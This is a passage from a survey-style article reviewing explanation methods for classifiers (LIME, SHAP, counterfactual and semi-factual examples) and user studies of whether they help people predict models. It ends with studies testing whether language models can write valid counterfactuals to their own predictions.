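| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| LLiMe, which paraphrases freely | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

The low figures for LLiMe suggest that fluent text isn't enough. A free paraphrase changes several things at once, so the regression can't separate their effects on the prediction.

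Mihaila and colleagues blame LIME's low figures on its broken sentences. But pure noise would give a figure near 0.5, so 0.255 means LIME tended to rank the marked words below the others. The way the comparison handled negative coefficients may be partly responsible. The test also covers only 150 short texts and measures agreement with people rather than with the classifier. A faithful explanation should disagree with people when the classifier relies on something they would ignore, as the film-review classifier in the MiCE experiments relied on ratings such as "7/10".

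### Thirteen students predict the model

To find out whether their selected sentences add anything to SHAP scores, Wu and colleagues recruited 13 graduate students who had experience with model explanations. In each round, a student saw a pair of questions, the duplicate-question model's prediction and the SHAP scores. The student could then write up to ten altered versions and see the prediction for each. They wrote six on average. The interface then disabled these queries and asked the student to predict the model's output on six new samples, in random order. Two came from each of three sources:

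- Polyjuice sentences that Wu and colleagues picked at random.
- Sentences by two other graduate students, who had access to the model and tried to write cases that would be surprising given the SHAP scores.
- Polyjuice sentences that the selection rule picked.

The participants were wrong about 45% of the sentences from the selection rule (plus or minus 6 percentage points), the highest error rate of the three sets of sentences. Guessing between two answers would give an error rate of 50%. The error rate for the expert sentences was also high, but writing them for just 20 pairs of questions took one and a half to two hours.

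A high error rate would mean little if the sentences were nonsense or barely related to the originals. An independent rater judged 95% of the selected Polyjuice sentences likely to have been written by a native speaker, compared with 85% of the expert ones. The selected sentences were also the closest to the originals in both wording and grammatical structure.

The students seem to have missed so much because the SHAP scores led them to focus on a few words, which left them with little evidence about the rest. In 84% of their edits, they changed a word whose score was in the top 15%. If they had changed one word at random each time, about 15% of their edits would have involved such a word.

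Testing a word once was not always enough either. One student replaced "help" with "play with", and the prediction changed to "not duplicate". The student then expected the same result for "find", but the model still predicted "duplicate".

### Do surprising examples improve later predictions?

The study shows that the selected sentences contain information the students lacked, even after seeing the scores and testing the model themselves, but not that seeing these sentences would have taught them anything general about the model. Testing that would require one group to study the selected sentences with the model's predictions and another to study random sentences with their predictions, after which both groups would predict the model's output on new sentences. There is reason for doubt, since participants in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) could edit texts and see the resulting predictions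 and explanations, but got no better at predicting the model's output on new texts.

Part of the error rate also follows from the design. The selection rule picks sentences that contradict the SHAP scores, and every participant had just seen those scores. Someone who trusted them completely could do worse than chance on such sentences. Without a group that saw no scores, the study can't separate errors due to the students' lack of knowledge from errors due to the scores.

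Surprising examples are also unusual by design. If the scores correctly predicted the effect of 95 changes out of 100, the display would still show examples from the other five. A user might conclude that the scores are worthless, or that the model is much more erratic than it is. Adding a few randomly selected sentences, or the share of sentences on which the scores were badly wrong, would give users some idea of how often the scores fail.

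Wu and colleagues give an example of this danger. They examined a model that predicts whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. The premise was that a woman is holding a baby by a window, and the hypothesis was that she is looking out of it. The model correctly predicted "neither". Changing "is" to "isn't" in the hypothesis made the model predict a contradiction, but with "is not" it still predicted "neither".

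The difference between "not" and "n't" in these two sentences did not generalize. Wu and colleagues generated negated hypotheses for 895 other cases in which the model had correctly predicted "neither", and adding "not" or "n't" each changed the prediction to a contradiction about 43% of the time. Putting "no" at the start of a noun phrase, as in "No woman", did so 92.8% of the time.

### Samples that leave the prediction unchanged

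A search for counterfactual examples discards every sample that keeps the original prediction, but some of these samples expose a fault in the classifier. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "It is great for kids", which a classifier labels positive. If the label is still positive after "no one" replaces "kids", the classifier has failed to account for a change that reverses the meaning. MiCE would discard this example because it keeps only edits that change the prediction.

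They found a similar fault in the model that compares sentences. The model correctly predicted that "two kids" are looking into a shop window when the premise said that a boy and a girl are gazing into it, but it made the same prediction for "three kids". Across many cases in which the hypothesis followed from the premise and contained a number, changing the number changed the prediction only 64.7% of the time, although Wu and colleagues expected it to do so every time. The figure fell to 30.2% when the premise didn't explicitly state the original number, so the model often seems to match numbers rather than count.

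Unchanged predictions also help people interpret a high importance score. In the "suicidal" example, a large change to a high-scoring word leaves the prediction unchanged. The example tests only one replacement for "in depression", and another might well flip the prediction.

For tabular data, researchers call such samples semi-factuals, or "even if" explanations. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (Aryal and Keane, 2026) describes an applicant called Mark, who has a credit score of 550 and was approved for a $20,000 loan. The semi-factual is that he would still have been approved even if he had asked for $65,000. Semi-factual methods search for the largest change to one feature that doesn't flip the prediction.

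Aryal and Keane also look for the feature that keeps the prediction the same. Their method moves from the original row to the semi-factual in small steps and computes each feature's SHAP contribution along the way. As Mark's loan grows, the contribution of the loan amount falls and that of his credit score rises, even though the score itself stays the same. The explanation is then that he could borrow $65,000 because his credit score is fair. The altered row shows how far the loan amount can change, and the importance scores suggest why.

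Fifteen people compared explanations with and without the added reason, and they chose the version with it 69% of the time for approved loans and 80% for refused ones. An earlier study, *The Utility of "Even if..." Semifactual Explanation to Optimise Positive Outcomes* (2023), asked people to rate semi-factuals and counterfactuals for both outcomes. They rated semi-factuals as more useful when the bank had approved the loan, which makes sense because an approved applicant has little need to know what would have led to a refusal. Both studies measured people's preferences but did not test whether the explanations helped them predict the model's decisions.

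### Choosing examples by what a user doesn't know

Polyjuice selects examples as if everyone expects what the SHAP scores suggest. But two people who see the same scores may have different gaps in their knowledge, so several researchers have tried to estimate what each user already understands. An early attempt, *Sequential Explanations with Mental Model-Based Policies* (2020), chose each explanation based on an estimate of the user's current understanding. In two of its three experiments, people predicted the model's behavior better on average than with the baseline methods.

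In *CX-ToM*, Akula, Wang and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to counterfactual explanations of an image classifier. Each explanation names the visual concepts that would have to appear or disappear for the classifier to choose another class, such as adding stripes to turn a dog into a thylacine. There are many possible classes, so the system chooses which alternative to discuss. It might explain why the classifier chose "woman" rather than "man" to a user who already trusts the classifier to recognise a person, and why it chose "woman" rather than "deer" to a user who doubts that it can.

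People studied 25 images and then predicted the classifier's output on eight new ones without seeing any explanations. The table shows the share they predicted correctly.

| What people saw while studying | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 21.4% | 28.1% |
| Predictions and LIME | 46.1% | 42.1% |
| Counterfactual concepts, not tailored | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Counterfactual concepts, tailored to the user | 72.1% | 74.5% |

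Most of the improvement came from the counterfactual concepts, and tailoring added only three or four percentage points. With 12 non-experts or five experts in each group and eight test images per person, this gain amounts to about three more correct predictions among the non-experts and fewer than two among the experts. The evidence for tailoring is therefore weak, and much weaker than the evidence for the concepts.

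Rong, Qian and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test of tailoring in *I-CEE*. Their system first asks a user to label some images and estimates which visual concepts the user relies on. It then selects training images that, by its estimate, the user would confidently label differently from the classifier. This draws on a psychology finding that people learn more from correcting a mistake they were sure about.

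In the study, 100 people each saw 20 images with explanations and then predicted the classifier's output on 15 new ones. Half saw images selected by I-CEE, and the rest saw images selected by an earlier method that models all users the same way. On traffic signs, the I-CEE group's accuracy was 11.5% higher, which was statistically significant. On birds, the groups did not differ significantly overall, although the I-CEE group did somewhat better on images the classifier had got wrong (46.3% correct compared with 40.3%).

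Unlike the Polyjuice study, this one required people to apply what they had learned to new inputs. But Rong and colleagues selected the images for a simulated user who merges the four classes in pairs, rather than for each participant. To make the participants think like that user, they first had everyone study images from all four classes under only two labels. The result supports choosing examples that fill a known gap in understanding, but doesn't show how well the system can find a real person's gaps. The examples were also whole training images, not altered copies of one input.

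Spillner, Zargham and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Uncommon Ground*, propose using a memory of past conversations instead. In their example, a household robot has put a birthday cake on the patio, and its owner asks why. The owner already knows that the cake must stay cool, so the useful answer might be that the cake doesn't fit in the fridge, or that it is colder outside than the owner thinks. The robot would use its memory to choose the fact that seems most likely to be new to the owner.

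The procedure Wu and colleagues used to test their participants could also help select which altered sentences to show a user. A system could ask the user to predict the model's output on a few altered sentences, then reveal the answers to those the user got wrong. It would then not have to infer what that user misunderstands from SHAP scores. A second round with new sentences would show whether the user had learned anything that carried over.

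## Tests of whether explanations help people predict a model

The Polyjuice study had no group that predicted the model's output without seeing SHAP scores, so it couldn't show whether the scores had helped. Other researchers have made that comparison, but they measure three different outcomes and often call all of them "understanding". One is simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the model's output on an input after seeing an explanation. The others are how well people feel they understand the model and whether they make better decisions with the model's help.

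People's ability to predict a model, the quality of their decisions and their confidence need not improve together. A loan officer who copies an accurate model will decide well even if they cannot predict what the model will recommend, and a persuasive explanation can raise people's confidence without improving their predictions or decisions.

### How to keep an explanation from giving away the answer

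Hase and Bansal (2020) used two kinds of test in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output on a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and the model's prediction for it, then predicts the output on an altered copy. Hase and Bansal call every altered copy a counterfactual, although half keep the original prediction.

Both tests would be too easy if people saw an explanation of the very input they had to predict. A LIME explanation, for example, includes the local model's estimate of the output, so a person could read the answer off it. The forward test avoids this by explaining some inputs and asking about others:

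1. Study 16 inputs with their true labels and the model's predictions.
2. Predict the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back.
3. Study the original 16 inputs again, this time with explanations.
4. Predict the output on the same new inputs again.

In the counterfactual test, people also predict twice. In the second round, they have an explanation for the original input, not the altered copy. Both tests measure the effect of explanations as the change in accuracy between the two rounds.

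Hase and Bansal also balanced the inputs so that the model was wrong as often as it was right. Someone who could recognise a positive review but knew nothing about the model would therefore score only 50%. People had to answer every question, so a method couldn't score well by applying only to a few easy inputs.

No participants went through both rounds without explanations, so part of any improvement could come from seeing the same material a second time. This would probably raise the figures for all methods by a similar amount.

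### Five kinds of explanation in 39 tests

The tests used two neural networks. One classified short film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Each participant saw one of five kinds of explanation:

- LIME gave weights for five words or columns.
- Anchor gave a rule, consisting of a few words or values that make the same prediction very likely whenever they are present.
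- Decision Boundary gave a counterfactual example. It sampled 10,000 altered copies, kept those with the other prediction and chose the one with the fewest changes. It then showed the route to that copy one edit at a time, with the model's score at each step.
- Prototype gave a similar known case and the features that made it similar.
- Composite combined the other four, but showed only the full set of changes that flipped the prediction, without the route.

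Thirty-two undergraduates, all with some training in computer science or statistics, took 39 tests and gave 2,166 answers. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The left two columns and the right two columns split the same answers in different ways.

| | Film reviews | Income rows | Forward tests | Counterfactual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
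| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Of the 20 changes, only LIME's on the income rows and Prototype's in the counterfactual tests are statistically significant. Even these could be due to chance, because ten independent comparisons would give at least one significant result about 40% of the time if no explanation had any effect. Prototype is also a classifier itself, so its explanations describe a different model from the one LIME and Decision Boundary explain.

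The counterfactual method has no clear effect anywhere in the table, but the study doesn't show that it fails. On the income rows, its interval runs from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 15. LIME did 6 points better there, plus or minus about 13.

The Composite result is equally unclear. The Composite condition included LIME, yet accuracy on the income rows hardly changed. Four explanations at once may have been too much to read, or the difference from LIME alone may be due to chance. No participants saw only LIME and a counterfactual example, so the study did not directly test the pairing.

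One film review shows why a counterfactual example can be hard to use. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive and an altered copy, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", as negative. Decision Boundary produced a different negative version, "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events". This example is accurate, but it doesn't show whether "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid" would have the same effect. LIME was no better, since it gave all five of its words weights below 0.04. After seeing explanations, people gave only seven correct answers out of 13.

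### Which way will the prediction move?

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, asked people a narrower question, whether increasing one feature of a row would increase the model's output. They recruited 80 people online and gave 20 of them LIME scores, 20 SHAP scores and 20 no explanation. The other 20 got explanations from a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature. Everyone practised on 15 questions with feedback, then answered 15 more without it. The questions came from many different models, so people had to learn how to read the scores instead of memorising one model's behaviour.

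In a separate study, Chen and colleagues asked another 80 people whether a model's training data contained a particular fault. In the faulty data, the average age of 38 replaced the real ages of some high earners.

| Explanation | People: direction of change | Trained program: direction of change | People: faulty data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 69.4% ± 12.4 | 99.7% | 48.0% ± 5.4 |
| SHAP | 41.4% ± 6.1 | 64.9% | 67.4% ± 11.5 |
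| GAM | 45.7% ± 7.2 | 63.5% | 64.4% ± 7.2 |
| No explanation | 48.6% ± 5.6 | 60.3% | 40.7% ± 5.2 |

People with LIME scores did significantly better on the direction question than any other group, while those with SHAP scores did no better than guessing. This is unsurprising for SHAP, because the sign of a SHAP score doesn't have to match the direction of change. The SHAP group's interval lies entirely below 50%, but so does the interval for people who looked for faulty data without an explanation, so this is weak evidence that SHAP scores misled people.

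The results of the trained program help explain why participants failed. The program was a machine-learning model given 1,000 practice examples and the same information as the participants. It also did poorly with SHAP scores, so those scores contained little of the information the question required. With LIME scores it was almost perfect, and it reached 94.5% accuracy after 16 examples. The LIME scores therefore contained the necessary information, but many participants didn't learn to use it.

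The ranking of the methods reversed for the faulty data. Here, participants saw plots of the scores for 1,000 rows at once, and SHAP made the unusual cluster at age 38 easier to find. A method that helps people predict the effect of a change may therefore be a poor choice for finding data errors.

Chen and colleagues present Hase and Bansal's LIME result on income data as evidence about forward simulation. But the figures they cite, 81.9% with LIME and 70.7% without, combine the forward and counterfactual tests.

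### Finding a change that flips the prediction

In other studies, people make the change themselves. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) summarized a neural network for 340 people with either a set of weights for six features, a small decision tree with thresholds (like the trees that LORE uses), or a random alternation between the two. Both summaries described the whole network, not a single prediction. People first predicted the network's output, then tried to flip it by changing one feature.

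For a network that rated wines, people with the tree found a flip in 26.8% of attempts, compared with 43.6% for people with the weights, even though a tree displays the values at which the outcome changes. People with the tree tended to make small changes that only just crossed its thresholds, and those thresholds didn't match the network's decision boundary well. LORE's suggested rows often fail for the same reason.

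For a network that classified mushrooms, neither group was significantly better at finding flips, but people who could see the tree predicted the output better (78.7% against 65.6%). People who alternated between weights and rules predicted no better with an explanation on the screen than without one. Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded 300 people who failed a comprehension check, so these results leave out people who found the explanations hard to follow.

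Participants in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* edited hotel reviews to lower a classifier's confidence in its prediction that a review was genuine or fake. Those who saw a linear classifier's word weights highlighted flipped 36.7% of predictions, compared with 8.2% for those who saw no highlights. After the highlights were removed, the first group flipped 16.0% and the second 15.0%. The highlights helped people edit the reviews they appeared on, but gave them little lasting advantage on new reviews.

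The researchers also trained BERT, a neural language model, on the same task. Word weights from a linear model trained to imitate BERT helped people lower BERT's confidence, but highlights from LIME didn't. The weights apply to all reviews, so people could reuse what they learned from one review on the next.

### Feeling that one understands

Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. LIME had the highest average rating on both datasets (4.8 for reviews and 5.4 for income rows), and Composite was close behind. Decision Boundary averaged 3.9 and 4.6. Higher ratings were not reliably associated with correct predictions of the model's output. On the reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

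In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024), participants considered LIME the most useful of three explanation methods, but they predicted the detectors' decisions less accurately after seeing its explanations than before. SHAP helped their predictions most. Practice should have made participants more accurate the second time, which makes the drop with LIME harder to dismiss.

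Written explanations can have a similar effect. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions and asked them to predict its answers to altered versions. For example, one altered version of "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" replaces the car with a sports car. The explanations were GPT-4's own accounts of its reasoning, not importance scores or counterfactual examples.

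With the explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Accuracy rose most, by 6 percentage points, when the altered question supplied extra facts, and fell by 2 points on questions that GPT-3.5 had written. Hong and Roth acknowledge that the study is too small to measure small effects well, so the rise in accuracy is much less clear than the rise in confidence.

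Automatic metrics cannot replace asking people. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* compared standard metrics, such as distance and sparsity, with people's ratings of counterfactuals on three datasets. The correlations were generally weak and varied between datasets, so people may not find a counterfactual a good explanation even when it changes the input very little.

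### Language models in place of participants

Human studies are slow and expensive, so many researchers now ask a language model to make the predictions instead, but the results can be very different. When Hong and Roth gave their task to two language models, explanations raised accuracy by about 15 points for the stronger model and 31 for the weaker, compared with 2 points for people. On questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for two independent coin tosses.

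A later study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), put importance scores into words and used only a language model as the predictor. Three small language models answered questions about a passage, and the predictor had to predict their answers to another question about the same passage. Naming the most important word changed the predictor's accuracy by between −1.1 and +0.6 points, while quoting the most important sentence raised it by 10 to 17 points.

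The models' step-by-step reasoning helped even more, raising accuracy by 18 to 24 points. But reasoning from one model also helped predict the others. Llama's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points for its own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for the other models'. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage, not about how a particular model behaves.

The strength of the predictor also matters. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two language models' explanations of their own behaviour didn't help any of five predictors. Training the models to explain themselves better helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the new explanations were specific and often wrong. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) adds that a language model can make its prediction without using the explanation. Its accuracy is then weak evidence of the explanation's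 value to a person.

### Deciding better with the model's help

In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) measured decisions and predictions separately. They randomly assigned 236 people to one of four groups. One group got no explanation of an AI's house-price estimates, and another got SHAP scores. The third got point counterfactuals, which give the nearest set of feature values that would lower the estimate by €50,000. The fourth got interval counterfactuals, which give a range for each feature instead of a single value.

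People saw a house, the AI's estimate and the explanation, and then estimated the true price. Only the interval group had a significantly smaller error than the group without explanations. The reductions were 0.16 standard deviations for intervals, 0.12 for point counterfactuals and 0.10 for SHAP. These three reductions didn't differ significantly, so the study doesn't support the authors' claim that intervals are better than the other explanations.

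In the next part, people predicted the AI's estimate for houses where they could not see it. The four groups did about equally well, so the interval group's better price estimates don't seem to come from understanding the AI better. The intervals may simply have led people to stay closer to the estimate on the screen. When people later chose between the AI's judgement and their own, the interval group did choose the AI more often, except when some of the house's features were hidden. Relying on the AI helped here because it was usually more accurate than the participants, but the same habit would lead to larger errors with a worse model.

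In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people approve or refuse eight loans each. Importance scores and counterfactuals were both associated with more correct decisions. The p-values, which give the chance of a difference at least this large if there were no effect, were 0.035 for importance scores and 0.015 for counterfactuals. Neither met the threshold of 0.01 that Cau and Spano had set. People rated the counterfactuals as harder to understand than the importance scores, although the evidence of better decisions was stronger for counterfactuals.

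A follow-up analysis accounted for whether the AI was right about each loan. If the analysis used the usual coding, counterfactuals raised the log-odds of a correct decision by 0.87 when the AI was wrong and by only 0.03 when it was right. Helping people catch a model's mistakes would be valuable, but the analysis was exploratory, and the result needs a study designed to test it.

Neither study included a group that saw importance scores and counterfactuals together, although Cau and Spano recommend combining styles of explanation. Such a test would need about 1,400 independent answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 65% and 70% accuracy, and several answers from one person aren't independent. Hase and Bansal had between 179 and 320 answers for each method on each dataset.

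## Language models asked for counterfactuals to their own predictions

Most of the explanations so far came from methods that query a model from outside, but a large language model that classifies an input can also write its own counterfactual. This takes only one more request and doesn't require building a sampler. But the model proposes the altered input before anyone has run it, so the proposal is in effect a prediction of how the model would classify that input, and it may be wrong.

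### Testing the edit in a fresh conversation

*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) tests such proposals in two separate conversations. In its example, a language model screens applicants for a senior software job.

1. Give the model a résumé and ask whether the applicant is a good fit. It answers no.
2. In the same conversation, ask for an edit of at most five words that would make it answer yes. Llama 2 changed the applicant's degree from biology to computer science.
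3. Open a new conversation and ask the original question about the edited résumé. The edit is valid if the answer is now yes.

Papers on this subject often call every proposed edit a "counterfactual", including those that fail the third step. They also tend to call the share that pass "faithfulness", which is the same as validity here.

The new conversation matters because a model that can still see the earlier request for a yes may answer yes for that reason alone. To measure this effect, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, asked seven open models to revise school maths problems so that the answer would become a given number. One Mistral model gave the required number in 86% of cases with the earlier conversation still in view, but in none in a fresh conversation. The earlier conversation can also lower the figure. On film reviews,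 a model trained to write out its reasoning switched to the target label 92% of the time in a fresh conversation and 54% of the time with the earlier one in view.

In one maths problem, a box ends up weighing 16 pounds. Llama 3.1 had to change the problem so that its answer would be 25. It raised the first weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. In a fresh conversation, the model answered 26 to the changed problem.

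Madsen and colleagues regard a failed test as weaker evidence than a passed one, because a different prompt might have produced a valid edit. But a model could easily pass by rewriting the whole résumé as that of an experienced programmer, which wouldn't show which detail led to the refusal. A useful test therefore has to measure how much of the edit was necessary.

### Small tables with a prediction for every row

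Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured this exactly by using tables small enough to query in full. Each table contains every combination of a few features:

- Income: 80 ages and 24 levels of education, or 1,920 people. The model predicts whether each earns more than $50,000.
- House prices: area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, or 1,600 houses. The model predicts whether each costs more than $1.5 million.
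- Heart disease: age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, or 1,936 patients. The model predicts whether each has the disease.

They first collected a model's prediction for every row, which gave them its whole decision boundary within the table. They then asked the model for a counterfactual to each prediction and looked up the stored prediction for the row it proposed. The test compares the model's proposals only with its own predictions, so it doesn't matter whether the model is right about real houses.

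For distance, they used the average change per feature, as a share of that feature's range:

$$d(z,z')=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\frac{|z_k-z'_k|}{\max(z_k)-\min(z_k)}$$

Here $p$ is the number of features, and a distance of 1 separates opposite corners of the table. If $z^*$ is the nearest row to $z$ with the other prediction, the excess distance of a proposal $z'$ is

$$d(z,z')-d(z,z^*)$$

In one case, a model had to change the features of a house so that it would predict a lower price. The house had 8,000 square feet, one bedroom, four bathrooms and three floors. The model proposed 2,000 square feet, two bathrooms and two floors, a change with a distance of 0.41. Reducing only the area, to 6,000 square feet, has a distance of 0.05. If that had been enough to lower the prediction, the excess distance would be 0.36.

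Seven models received two versions of the request. The free version asked only for a revision that would change the model's answer. The minimal version explained the distance measure and asked for the smallest change that would put the row just across the model's decision boundary. Each cell below gives the validity, then the average excess distance of the valid proposals.

| Model | Income, free | Income, minimal | Houses, free | Houses, minimal | Heart, free | Heart, minimal |
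|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 99%, 0.15 | 50%, 0.02 | 100%, 0.32 | 15%, 0.01 | 100%, 0.19 | 32%, 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100%, 0.14 | 15%, 0.03 | 100%, 0.41 | 10%, 0.01 | 100%, 0.30 | 25%, 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 89%, 0.11 | 11%, 0.01 | 92%, 0.35 | 13%, 0.01 | 94%, 0.41 | 34%, 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 93%, 0.06 | 10%, 0.01 | 78%, 0.30 | 21%, 0.03 | 91%, 0.30 | 25%, 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100%, 0.11 | 67%, 0.02 | 100%, 0.37 | 18%, 0.07 | 100%, 0.47 | 23%, 0.07 |
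| GPT-4.1 | 99%, 0.15 | 52%, 0.03 | 100%, 0.38 | 19%, 0.05 | 100%, 0.34 | 19%, 0.01 |
| o3 | 100%, 0.16 | 50%, 0.02 | 100%, 0.42 | 40%, 0.01 | 100%, 0.50 | 32%, 0.02 |

When o3 was free to choose any counterfactual, it flipped its prediction every time, but it went past the nearest flip by 16% to 50% of the table's span. When it had to raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the table in 46% of cases. Anyone who knows that bigger houses cost more could propose the same house, and the proposal doesn't show where the model's threshold lies.

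Asking for minimal changes led to the opposite failure, with most of the proposed changes too small to cross the decision boundary. Average validity fell from 97% to 36% on the income data, from 96% to 20% on the house prices and from 98% to 27% on the heart data.

The small excess distances in the minimal columns overstate how well the models did, because they cover only successful proposals. The smallest possible change to a house is 500 square feet, so a model that always changed the area by that amount would flip only the houses right beside its boundary, yet every success would have an excess distance of zero. The smaller DeepSeek model's results on house prices resemble this. Only 12.8% of its minimal proposals were valid, but 11.6% were the nearest possible flip. Across all models and tables, the minimal request produced the nearest flip for 14.9% of rows, compared with 2.9% for the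 free request.

### Other explanations for the failures

The result held when Mayne and colleagues tried three other distance measures with Llama 3.3, including the weighted sum of absolute changes that Wachter and colleagues proposed. Validity was still 100% for free requests and 12% to 13% for minimal ones. They describe this as a test on house prices, but the figures they give for their main distance measure are those from the income data, so it is unclear which table they used.

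Rewording the requests also made little difference. With Llama on the house prices, none of the 20 rewordings of each request produced proposals that were both valid and minimal. Making the models' answers more random hardly changed the results either.

A third possibility is that the decision boundary moves when the wording changes slightly. If this changes many of a model's predictions, a proposal could fail through bad luck. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question 50 times and found that Llama's predictions changed only in a narrow band around the boundary. Of the proposals that originally failed, 91.4% failed under all 50 wordings.

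Weaker models may have struggled with the arithmetic. When asked to pick the nearest of four houses, the models without step-by-step reasoning were right 58% to 72% of the time. But the two DeepSeek models scored about 99% and o3 scored 100%, so arithmetic can't explain their failures.

The most likely cause is that the models didn't predict their own answers. Mayne and colleagues read 30 samples of the larger DeepSeek model's written reasoning about house prices and found no explicit attempt to do so. The model relied instead on general facts, such as "More bathrooms usually mean a higher price". When they told it to consider at least five candidate houses and predict its own answer for each, validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and many of the predictions were wrong. However, this evidence comes from one model, and written reasoning may not include everything that affects a model's output.

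### Film reviews, sentence pairs and model size

Results on text were more encouraging. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative and judged whether one sentence follows from another. The study then asked them to make minimal edits that would change their own answers.

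The table gives the share of edits that did so. In the "direct" columns, the request named only the target label. In the "words first" columns, the model first listed the words that had caused its prediction, then had to change as few of them as possible and nothing else.

| Model | Reviews, direct | Reviews, words first | Sentence pairs, direct | Sentence pairs, words first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
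| LLaMA 1B | 3.0% | 3.5% | 22.4% | 10.8% |
| LLaMA 3B | 43.7% | 46.2% | 20.7% | 24.8% |
| LLaMA 8B | 79.9% | 93.5% | 64.8% | 64.3% |
| LLaMA 70B | 82.4% | 89.4% | 87.2% | 87.3% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 16.6% | 11.6% | 52.8% | 55.4% |
| Qwen 3B | 21.6% | 28.6% | 55.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 64.8% | 80.9% | 80.0% | 85.4% |
| Qwen 14B | 80.9% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 32B | 92.0% | 82.4% | 94.7% | 90.3% |
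| Qwen 72B | 94.0% | 82.9% | 93.7% | 92.0% |

Validity rose by an average of about 12 percentage points each time the number of parameters doubled, but the gains varied widely. With the direct request on film reviews, the LLaMA models gained 77 points from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters (three doublings), but only 2.5 points from 8 billion to 70 billion (roughly three more).

Kalyvas and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models better identify what their own decisions depend on. But larger models may instead write edits that would change almost any classifier's label, like the film-review edits in *iFlip* (2026), most of which also changed a second classifier's label. Running each model's edits on the other nine models would help separate the two explanations. If the edits changed the other models' labels just as often, they would be weak evidence of self-knowledge. The smallest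 models may also have given nearly every review the same label, so that hardly any edit could have changed it.

### Naming the important words first

The words-first request combines an importance ranking with a counterfactual, much as LIME-C does, but the model supplies the important words itself. Kalyvas and colleagues also tried a third request, which continued the conversation in which the model made its prediction. The figures are plain averages over the 20 combinations of model and task.

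| Request | Validity | Share of text changed | Share of edits in passages that people had marked as relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 61.8% | 25% | 40% |
| Same conversation | 65.4% | 24% | 43% |
| Words first | 62.9% | 20% | 46% |

Naming the words first led to smaller edits that matched human judgement better. Kalyvas and colleagues also conclude that it made edits flip the prediction less often, but their figures support this only in part. Edits from the words-first request flipped the prediction less often than those from the same-conversation request in 13 of the 20 cases. However, the printed prompts for the words-first request start a new conversation, so the difference could come from that change or from naming the words. The direct request also starts a new conversation. Compared with it, naming the words raised validity, the rate at which edits flip the prediction, in 11 cases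 and lowered it in nine. The loss is clearest for the three largest Qwen models, whose average validity fell from 90.0% to 84.2%.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tried a similar request with seven models on six datasets, with less favourable results. Naming the important parts first lowered validity in 30 of the 42 model-dataset combinations and raised it in 11. It made the edits smaller on only some datasets.

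An importance ranking can therefore make a counterfactual look better without making it more valid. The list of words is another self-report, and if it omits a word that the prediction depends on, the model may not be allowed to make the edit that would change the prediction. A list that people agree with can still be wrong, as the MiCE classifier's reliance on ratings showed. Which kind of self-report is better can also depend on the model. On film reviews, Madsen and colleagues found that Llama 2 did best when it wrote counterfactuals, while Mistral did best when it listed important words.

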